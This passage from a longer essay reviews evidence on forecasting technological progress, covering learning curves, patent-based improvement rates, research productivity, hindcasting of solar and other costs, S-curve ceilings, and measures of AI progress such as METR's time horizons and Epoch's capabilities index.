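This evidence doesn't establish that small units cause fast learning. In the same study, more expensive units had many more parts, and unit cost accounted for 77% of the variation in the number of parts. Complexity could explain much of the apparent effect of size. Survival may also bias the sample, because a small product that fails to get cheaper usually disappears before anyone has collected decades of cost data, whereas governments kept nuclear power going while its costs rose. Large units can improve too. Larger plants account for almost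 three-quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970.

A better test would vary unit size within a single technology. Small modular reactors, which several companies hope to build in factories, could eventually provide that test, but nobody has built enough reactors of one design to measure a learning rate.

Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt put more weight on standardisation in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020). They compared 12 low-carbon technologies and attributed differences in how fast costs fell to the complexity of the design and the need to customise it for each site or buyer. According to a summary by IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university, very complex technologies take a long time to refine because engineers can hardly simulate them or test them in a laboratory. Customisation slows learning because a lesson from one site may not apply at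 the next.

A solar module is simple and identical everywhere, while most nuclear plants are complex and need a lot of site-specific work. France and South Korea provide a partial test of standardisation because both reduced customisation without making reactors much simpler. Repeating a design lowered costs in both, though only slowly in South Korea, but not in the US. So standardisation probably helps, but it has never given nuclear power a learning rate close to solar's.

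With 12 technologies and two characteristics, it is easy to find an explanation that fits, especially when the people rating each technology already know how its costs turned out. Malhotra and Schmidt called for replicable measurements of complexity and customisation.

### Predicting improvement from patents

Patents offer a way to compare far more technologies. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), by Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee, sorts US patents into 1,757 technologies and estimates how fast the performance of each improves. These technologies cover 97% of US patents, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*. The estimates range from 2% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216% for systems that exchange information over several channels. An earlier version put the top rate at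 229%.

More than 80% of the technologies improve by less than 25% a year. Solar power is one of them. The number of watts that a dollar buys has risen by about 13% a year, and solar power became cheap because it kept up this ordinary rate for a very long time.

Technologies tend to improve faster when their patents cite earlier patents that are more central. A patent is central if many chains of citations between other patents pass through it. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, found that centrality accounts for 64% of the variation in improvement rates. They chose it over other predictors by repeatedly leaving out some technologies and predicting their rates from the rest. Centrality probably predicts improvement because some fields build on ideas that many other fields are also developing, as solar manufacturers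 did when they borrowed from chipmakers. But citations accumulate over time, so a field's patents may also become central because the field improved quickly.

The method relies on measured rates for only 30 technologies, whose patents make up less than 15% of the total. The fastest predictions are mostly for software and algorithms, and Singh told MIT News that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured long-run performance in software. A rate of 216% a year means a 100,000-fold improvement in ten years, and there is little data to check it against. The estimates are more useful for ranking technologies than for forecasting any single one. Singh and his co-authors have founded a company to develop the method, which gives them a commercial interest in its success.

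This method can't predict a case like nuclear construction either. Its equation predicts the logarithm of the improvement rate, so every predicted rate is positive. It also estimates technical performance, which can improve while construction becomes slower and more expensive.

### The research behind a straight line

The number of patents in a field turned out to be a weak guide to how fast the field improves. More research can still be essential for keeping up the pace within one technology. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their calculation starts from

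growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by a scientist's wage. If a company spends $80 million when scientists earn $80,000, it has 1,000 effective researchers, even if half the money pays for equipment.

According to the magazine Asterisk, chip density grew by a steady 35% a year between 1971 and 2014 (compounded continuously, which doubles it every two years). Research effort grew 18-fold over the same period, or nearly 7% a year, so research productivity must have fallen at the same rate. These two trends cancelled out, so neither is visible on a logarithmic plot of density, which is a straight line. Anyone who extends that line is also assuming, perhaps without realising it, that the number of researchers will keep growing.

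If effort had stopped growing, progress would have slowed gradually. About 21.5 doublings took place in those 43 years, so each one needed roughly 14% more researchers than the last. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would instead take about 14% longer. If research productivity keeps falling in this way, the growth rate t years after effort levels off is

g = g₀ / (1 + r·t)

where g₀ is the earlier growth rate of density and r is the earlier growth rate of effort.

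| Doublings of density | Years if effort keeps growing | Years if effort stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 14 |
| 10 | 20 | 42 |
| 15 | 30 | 97 |

The growth rate halves after 1/r years, or about 15 years for chips. If effort had been growing by 70% a year, the growth rate would halve in less than a year and a half. A trend is therefore more fragile when its input grows quickly, which matters for AI because its inputs have grown much faster than 7% a year. The design-complexity model has a similar implication because each halving of cost takes more attempts than the one before.

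Corn may be a real example of steady improvement with constant research effort. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy writes that American agricultural research stayed roughly level between 1980 and 2008, while yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre every year, from around 100 to 150. That yearly gain was 1.5% of the yield at the start and 1% at the end. However, Bloom and colleagues counted only research aimed at raising the yields of particular crops, and found that it had grown at least sixfold since 1969. By that count, corn is another case of rising effort.

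Some critics reject percentage growth as the standard. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so it is unsurprising that the next doubling took 25 times as many researchers (the estimate at the time). Measured by transistors added, each researcher was achieving far more than before. This is a fair objection to the phrase "harder to find", but it doesn't help a forecaster extending an exponential trend, because such a trend is defined by percentage growth.

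Transistor density is also only one measure of a chip. Clancy cites an essay by Kressel, who agrees that doubling density has become harder but thinks progress in other respects, such as energy efficiency, keeps the overall pace strong. Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel argue that much progress comes from inventing new kinds of technology, which a study of any single kind will miss. Bloom and colleagues had partly tested this idea with broader measures, such as years of life saved by medicine and the sales of whole companies, and found falling research productivity there too. However, a company's sales depend on much more than its research.

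*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent challenge to the view that ideas are getting harder to find. It followed the patents of all US companies over 45 years. The average company's ratio of patents to research spending appears to have risen by about 50% since 1977, according to Asterisk, but the data vary too much to be sure that it rose. Breakthrough patents per research dollar have tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, a sign that other inventors built on it. But companies now grow less for a given number of patents, so the difficulty may lie in turning inventions into sales.

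Patent counts are an imperfect measure of ideas, because companies can patent more without inventing more. The study is still good evidence against the claim that ideas are running out across the whole economy. It weakens the result for chips much less, because Bloom and colleagues measured the transistor density of the chips themselves. Weak competition or slow adoption can hold back a company's growth without changing how many transistors fit on a square millimetre.

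Solar prices fell much more slowly after the US cut its support for research and panel purchases in the 1980s, which fits the idea that effort matters. Because research and purchases shrank together, we can't tell from the slowdown which mattered more. Nuclear power shows that spending isn't enough, because its costs rose during the years when France and the US were building most of their reactors.

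Chipmakers could afford 18 times as much research because many more people bought transistors as they became cheaper, and those sales funded the next round of improvement. Solar manufacturers gained a similar source of income once Germany's subsidies created a large market. When reactors became more expensive, American utilities stopped ordering them, which left reactor builders with less money and fewer chances to learn how to cut costs.

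## How well do early data predict what a technology will do next?

Complexity, unit size and patents can at best rank technologies by how fast they are likely to improve. Forecasters usually estimate a technology's future cost by extending its own past trend. Researchers test this method by hindcasting. They choose a past year, make a forecast using only earlier data, and compare the forecast with what happened.

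### Testing the laws on old data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law, which relates cost to time, came close behind. A formula based only on yearly production did worse over short periods, which suggests that past experience matters as well as the current scale of production. A formula that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison. Extra adjustable constants let a formula fit chance variations in past data that won't recur.

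The choice of formula mattered much less than the choice of technology. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

The team also used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error was therefore a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21.

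### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. A shock has a permanent effect. After a bad year, the forecaster expects costs to fall at the usual rate from the new, higher level, not to return to the old trend line. The forecast for τ years ahead is y + μτ, and its expected squared error is

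K² · (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate μ. The τ comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m comes from misjudging μ, since a small mistake in the slope becomes a large one over many years. More data reduce only the τ²/m part, so even a perfect record of the past leaves the error from future shocks.

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew over time much as the formula implies, but were about twice as large. Bad years tend to follow bad years, so shocks add up faster than they would if they were independent. When Farmer and Lafond let 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next, the expected errors matched the actual ones at nearly every horizon, but they had chosen 63% to produce this match. The estimate from the technologies'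 cost records was about 25%. The test is therefore better evidence for how errors grow than for how large they are.

The table applies this corrected formula to a technology as volatile as solar panels, with K = 0.15. About two-thirds of outcomes should lie within the stated factor of the forecast, so a factor of 2 means between half and double the forecast.

| Years ahead | Error factor with 6 years of data | Error factor with 34 years of data |
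|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

The figures for six years of data are somewhat too low, because such a short record also gives a poor estimate of K.

Technologies that improve faster are harder to forecast. The cost of DRAM computer memory fell by about 36% a year, with a K of 0.38, while the cost of geothermal electricity fell by 5% a year, with a K of 0.02. Across the 53 technologies, K rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement.

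Lafond and colleagues extended the method to Wright's law and tested it on 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, even though they supplied it with the actual figures for later production, which no real forecaster would have. Their formula for its expected squared error, leaving out the carry-over of shocks, is

σ² · (τ + (τ²/m) · f² / (p² + s²))

where σ is the size of the yearly shocks, p and f are the average growth rates of cumulative production in the past and the future, and s² is the variance of past growth. If production always grows at the same rate, s is zero, f equals p, and the formula is the same as for Moore's law. Erratic growth in the past makes Wright's law more accurate, because it shows how costs respond to production. But if production starts growing twice as fast as before, the part of the error that comes from misjudging the slope becomes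 four times as large. Wright's law is therefore least certain when someone plans an unprecedented expansion, which is also when it is most useful, because Moore's law ignores production altogether.

### A ten-year forecast for solar panels

In 2013 a solar module cost $0.82 per watt. Farmer and Lafond had data on 33 yearly price changes, in which the natural logarithm of the price changed by an average of μ = −0.10 a year, with a standard deviation of K = 0.15. Their method extends that average over ten years, giving a central forecast for 2023 of 0.82 · e^(−0.10 × 10), or $0.30 per watt in 2013 dollars.

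Without carry-over between shocks, the expected squared error would be 0.15² · (10 + 100/33), or 0.29. The carry-over raises it to 0.53, which gives a standard deviation of 0.73 in the logarithm of the price, or a factor of 2.1 in the price itself. The price therefore had about a two-thirds chance of landing between $0.15 and $0.62, and a 95% chance of landing between $0.07 and $1.26. There was about a one in twelve chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2023 than in 2013.

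Prices have since fallen faster than the central forecast. The benchmark export price of Chinese panels was $0.109 in July 2026, or about $0.08 in 2013 dollars. For 2026, the same method gives a central forecast of $0.22, with a 95% range of $0.04 to $1.21 and about a one in nine chance of a price as low as $0.08. This comparison slightly overstates the forecast's error, because Chinese export prices are lower than the world average that Farmer and Lafond used.

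A wide range of forecast prices also makes it hard to predict when one technology will become cheaper than another. Suppose a competitor cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and its price never changed. The central forecast has solar matching that price in 2024, but the chance that solar would be cheaper is about 10% in 2018 and only 72% in 2030. Even when a trend holds, the predicted date can easily be wrong by five years or more.

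### Did energy agencies and experts do better?

In 2014 the IEA published a scenario with an especially large role for renewables, in which solar panels supplied 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Farmer and Lafond instead extended solar's exponential growth and got 20% of all the world's energy by 2027. The IEA's figure now looks much too low, and Farmer and Lafond's much too high. Solar supplied just over 10% of electricity in the first half of 2026, and the IEA's current forecast of new capacity implies that it will pass 16% in the early 2030s. But electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so solar's share of the total is far below 20%. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production departs from exponential growth more than cost does.

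*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) found that the IEA's projections of solar costs were also too high, as were those of integrated assessment models, the large models of the economy and climate that inform the UN's climate panel. Nine modelling teams had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Over a decade, costs would fall by 23% at the average projected rate and by 80% at the actual rate.

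The IEA usually replies that its scenarios show what would happen under particular policies and are not predictions, since governments may adopt other policies. This is a fair defence of any single scenario, but a weaker defence of the cost figures, because Way and colleagues found that projected costs were too high even in scenarios with the most ambitious climate policies and the fastest technical progress. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* adds that energy modellers are often wrong even when they aim for realistic projections.

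Way and colleagues blame overly pessimistic projections on limits that modellers set, such as a minimum cost or a maximum rate of growth. Solar has already become cheaper than many of these minimum costs. Modellers set such limits because a model that factors in future cost declines from Wright's law may otherwise switch the whole world to solar implausibly fast. But the limits were guesses, and they all made the projections more pessimistic. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

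*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' estimates with forecasts from versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, checking both against the actual costs of six technologies in 2019. The forecasts looked at most ten years ahead. The models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre.

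Expert and model forecasts of costs were both too high in five of the six cases. All six were energy technologies, and many benefited from the same policies and markets, so these were not independent tests. The finding about the width of the ranges is probably more general. When Meng and colleagues collected forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again mostly narrower than the models', despite the experts' poor record.

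*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) found that in 2020 wind experts expected costs 50% lower than they had predicted in 2015. Social pressure may partly explain why the earlier predictions were higher. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in costs in ten years, as happened with solar.

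Experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite work showing that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Forecasters expected both the fall in solar costs and the rise in nuclear costs to slow or reverse, and they would have done better by extending each trend.

Experts may be more useful when they judge a technology's design instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which experts rate a technology's complexity and need for customisation. Researchers then project its costs using the learning rates of older technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of actual costs. But the experts already knew how those three had turned out, so a better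 test would use technologies that are still new.

### How have the forecasts of Way and colleagues fared?

Way and colleagues used the Wright's law method of Lafond and colleagues to forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. They first tested the method on all four by using earlier data to predict later costs that were already known. Most of the later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% forecast ranges. Forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate because the cost record was short and volatile.

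According to *The structure of technological learning*, short records also leave open whether all types of electrolyser share one experience curve or each type or region learns separately. Forecasts can differ considerably depending on which of these the forecaster assumes, even with the same learning rate.

Way and colleagues compared three futures for the world's energy system. In the fastest, solar, wind and batteries kept growing at somewhat below their long-run rates for about a decade, and fossil fuels largely disappeared by about 2050. Without counting any benefit to the climate, they estimated a roughly 80% chance that this future would cost less than staying with fossil fuels, and an expected saving of $5 trillion to $15 trillion. Their 95% range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 was about $2 to $40 per MWh.

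So far, the cost of solar power has fallen about as expected. World solar capacity roughly quadrupled between the end of 2020 and the end of 2025. At a learning rate of 20%, these two doublings should have cut costs by 36%. In 2025 money, the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by 37%, from about $70 per MWh in 2020 ($57 in 2020 money) to $44 in 2025.

Batteries have done slightly worse. In 2025 money, the average pack price fell 36%, from about $170 per kilowatt-hour in 2020 ($137 at the time) to $108 in 2025. Cumulative production probably grew five- or sixfold, which at the same learning rate implies a fall of 40 to 44%. Prices then rose 5% in 2026. This comparison is rougher because Way and colleagues based their forecasts on cells, not packs.

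These results are encouraging but not a strict test. With 34 years of data and solar's volatility, the typical forecast error after five years is a factor of 1.6, so a much smaller fall would also have been consistent with the forecast.

Solar deployment has probably fallen behind the fastest scenario. Solar output had grown by an average of 44% a year over three decades, but by only about 27% a year between 2020 and 2025. Way and colleagues did not try to forecast deployment, but predicting the price in a particular year with Wright's law requires a deployment forecast.

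### Why early data hide the ceiling

Forecasters usually predict deployment by fitting an S-curve, but its ceiling is very hard to estimate from early data. The table shows two logistic curves. Curve A has a ceiling of 100, a growth constant k of 0.30 and an inflection point in year 15. Curve B has a ceiling of 1,000, a k of 0.28 and an inflection point just after year 24.

| Year | Curve A | Curve B |
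|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 18.4 |
| 15 | 50 | 71 |
| 20 | 82 | 236 |
| 30 | 99 | 835 |

For the first ten years, the curves never differ by more than 4%. Real sales figures often vary by more than that because of a recession, a subsidy or a change in counting method. A forecaster in year ten with only these numbers could not tell whether the market would grow another fivefold or another fiftyfold, because slightly slower growth with a distant ceiling looks almost the same as slightly faster growth with a near one.

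In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) tested how well early data predict the rest of a technology's adoption curve. He generated 10,000 artificial adoption histories from a logistic curve with random noise and fitted a curve to the early part of each. When the data reached only 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 40% of its true value. The fitted inflection point came about three years too early. The ceiling estimates remained too low until the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve, but estimates of the growth constant were about right throughout.

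The estimates also depended on the fitting method, so two competent analysts could draw very different conclusions from the same early data. Wagenvoort's main method first converts the data so that a logistic curve becomes a straight line. When he used ordinary curve fitting on the unconverted data, the median estimate improved to 70% of the true ceiling, but the estimates became much less stable, with the middle half ranging from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times as much.

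Since the errors follow a pattern, Wagenvoort proposed a correction. He estimates the growth constant and the noise, simulates many histories with those values, and measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short of the true ones. He then scales up the estimate from the real data by the same factor. In simulations this removed most of the bias.

The correction works less well for solar power. Applied to data up to 2024, it gave 9,035 GW of capacity by 2030, nearly five times the 1,852 GW of 2024. The world added about 511 GW in 2025 by a comparable count, so reaching that level by 2030 would now require adding more than 1,300 GW a year, over twice what the IEA expects. Wagenvoort presents the figure as a demonstration of the method, which assumes that growth follows a logistic curve with a particular kind of noise.

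### What 120 adoption histories add

Many technologies do not follow a logistic curve. Wagenvoort compiled 120 histories of adoption and growth covering several centuries and found that they were systematically asymmetric, with a slowdown after the inflection point that did not mirror the earlier acceleration.

Asymmetry makes the ceiling harder to estimate even after growth has begun to slow. The ceiling is twice the level at the inflection point on a logistic curve, which is symmetric, but about 2.7 times that level on a Gompertz curve, a common asymmetric alternative. A forecaster who identifies the inflection point correctly but assumes symmetry would put the ceiling of a Gompertz curve 26% too low.

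Wagenvoort and his co-authors used a more flexible curve, with the same degree of asymmetry for every technology, and it explained nearly 95% of the variation across 120 histories. Their forecasts start from the pattern in all 120 and adjust it as data on the new technology arrive. This is a sensible way to address the ceiling problem, because the histories of older technologies contain information that a young technology's own record lacks. When the method was tested on past data, actual outcomes fell within the stated ranges about as often as they should.

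The method's central forecast is that solar panels will produce about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, roughly 26 times today's output and comparable to all the useful energy the world now consumes. The 90% range is very wide, from 13,000 to 470,000 terawatt-hours. Even the bottom of that range is about four times today's output, so the method predicts fairly confidently that solar will keep growing, though how much is very uncertain.

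### The missing failures

The databases behind these tests contain few technologies that failed. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement, including crude oil, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity. This filter is reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they applied it to each complete record, including the years they later treated as unknown. Someone forecasting nuclear costs in 1970 could not have known to leave nuclear power out. Wagenvoort likewise kept only histories that covered a complete S-curve, which excludes products that disappeared after a promising start.

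Lafond and colleagues acknowledge a strong sample bias, since their data come mostly from published experience curves and people seldom publish a curve for a product that never got cheaper. Farmer and Lafond repeated their test on random halves of their data and got similar results, but this can't correct for technologies that were never in the database. The studies also aren't fully independent of one another, because Farmer co-wrote most of them and helped supervise Wagenvoort's thesis, and the cost studies share much of their data.

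According to Way and colleagues, the great majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation, and only a small group improves exponentially. A forecaster's most important decision may therefore be which group a new technology belongs to, but early data are a poor guide to that. A technology with solar's average improvement and volatility needs about nine years of data before its measured trend is two standard errors from zero. It needs about 17 years if bad years tend to follow bad years as strongly as Farmer and Lafond assumed.

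Lists of promising technologies made in advance avoid some of this bias, because nobody yet knows which ones will succeed. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the breakthroughs that *MIT Technology Review* had predicted and found a poor record. It suggests that the magazine focused too much on scientific advances, and that forecasters should instead watch for technologies that are already improving quickly, as computer chips did for decades. This would probably produce fewer false alarms, but forecasters who wait for a clear trend will notice each success later.

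## How fast has AI improved, and by which measure?

Neural networks showed no clear trend of improvement for about 50 years. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, and training on examples adjusts the strength of the connections between them. The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated an early one, the perceptron, in 1958, but neural networks became the dominant method for image recognition only after 2012. Funding for AI research collapsed twice in between, although computers kept getting faster throughout.

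### Two collapses and the results of 2012

Rosenblatt's perceptron learned to tell simple patterns apart, and newspapers reported the US Navy's hopes that later versions would walk, talk and be conscious. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons can't do some tasks that look easy, such as telling whether an odd or an even number of inputs are on. Networks with more layers can do these tasks, but nobody had a good way to train them. A harsh review by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 led the British government to cut most of its AI funding, and American military funding shrank at about the same time.

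Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, which apply rules that programmers write after interviewing specialists. These systems cost a lot to maintain and failed on cases nobody had foreseen. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed, because cheaper ordinary computers could do the same job. Work on neural networks continued on a small scale. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers, and by the late 1990s a network from Bell Labs was reading about a tenth of American cheques. Cheque reading was a niche market, like those that kept solar companies going before 2000.

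In the ImageNet contest, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto cut it to 15.3% with a neural network that ran on two graphics chips made for video games. By 2015 the winning rate was 3.6%. Errors fell 9% in 2011, 41% in 2012 and about 38% a year over the next three years.

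By AI Impacts' formula, the 2012 result was only about three years ahead of the earlier trend, far short of the ten years needed to count as a jump, though two contests are a poor basis for a trend. The lasting change was in the rate of progress, and it was possible because the inputs had crossed a threshold. Backpropagation was decades old, but chips had only just become fast enough, and labelled photographs numerous enough, for it to beat rival methods. Researchers also began to use far more computing power. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that growth in computing power sped up in about 2010, and that the amount used in AI training doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018.

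Language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, grew in the same way. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 had more than 100 times as many adjustable connections as GPT-2 of 2019. Most people first heard of such models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By one estimate, it had 100 million users within two months. The model behind it was only somewhat better than ones developers could already rent. ChatGPT's sudden popularity is an example of threshold crossing, since a free chat page made a gradually improving technology useful to people who couldn't program.

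### Driverless cars

For driverless cars, the threshold was reliability. In 2004 the best entry in a desert race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, covered about seven miles. A year later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin promised that ordinary people would be able to ride in driverless cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted a million Tesla robotaxis for the following year, but neither forecast came true on time.

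Progress hadn't stopped, though. California made companies report how often a safety driver had to take over. Waymo, Google's sister company, averaged about 1,200 miles between takeovers in 2015 and about 30,000 in 2020, so the distance nearly doubled each year. These figures are rough, because companies had some say in which takeovers to count and where to drive. But they suggest that the dates were missed less because progress stalled than because people misjudged how much more reliable a car must be to go from one good demonstration to millions of taxi rides.

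Waymo opened a robotaxi service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. It provided 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and more than 400,000 in February 2026, an eightfold increase in 21 months. Its competitor Cruise suspended service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, later gave up on robotaxis.

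### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, rates a system by its time horizon: the length of task, in human expert working time, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025. METR hires skilled programmers to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks range from picking out a file, which takes seconds, to writing fast code for a graphics chip, which takes about eight hours. The AI system then tries each task several times, a program marks the results, and METR fits a curve:

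ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p is the system's chance of success, α is higher for more capable systems, and β sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the t that makes the right-hand side zero. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. With that β, a system with a one-hour 50% horizon would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks.

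These percentages are averages over different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third. The time the system spends working is also usually several times shorter than the horizon.

Kwa and colleagues reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks instead of 170, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rate from a further update in November 2026.

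| Estimate | Time for the horizon to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. Switching to the larger set cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89 and raised GPT-5's estimated horizon from 138 minutes to 214. The slower rate in November is weak evidence of a slowdown because METR had changed the tasks again.

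The speed-up since 2023 could also be partly an illusion. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading systems crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, but their horizons kept growing fast afterwards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes that November, a doubling every 3.7 months. That is nearly twice as fast as the original estimate.

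The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons. If all of METR's human completion times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time wouldn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that grows with task length could still distort the rate, for instance if better programmers had attempted the harder tasks. In the January set, METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

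By early 2026 those tasks were almost too easy to measure the best systems. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's estimates using much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, it matches the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast.

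For its November update, METR also tested judgment, and the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models for coding and mathematics partly by having a computer check each answer, but no computer can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that AI systems did worse on messier software tasks but improved on them about as fast as on tidy ones. It will take more than one round of tests to establish whether the same holds for judgment.

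A 50% success rate is also far below what a taxi service needs. If METR's curve held at the extremes, a system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

### The Epoch index and the price of AI

METR's tasks are mostly about software. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In outline, it estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark from

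ln(p/(1 − p)) = a·(C − D)

where p is the model's score and a is how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Two models can be compared even if they took different benchmarks, provided that other models link the two sets. The drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, is that a point on the index has no meaning outside it, unlike an hour of human work.

In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores on Epoch's index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra leads in mathematics, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 in software engineering, so the ranking depends on which benchmarks are used. A two-point gap means little, since Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.1 a score of 166, probably because Epoch re-estimates the index as new results arrive.

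Like METR's horizons, the index began to rise faster in about 2024, and it may have sped up again since. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast as before on a version of the index since October 2025, which METR attributes mostly to AI helping with the research. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew the same data and found that a single jump, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits well. With so few models, it is hard to tell a jump from a change in growth rate.

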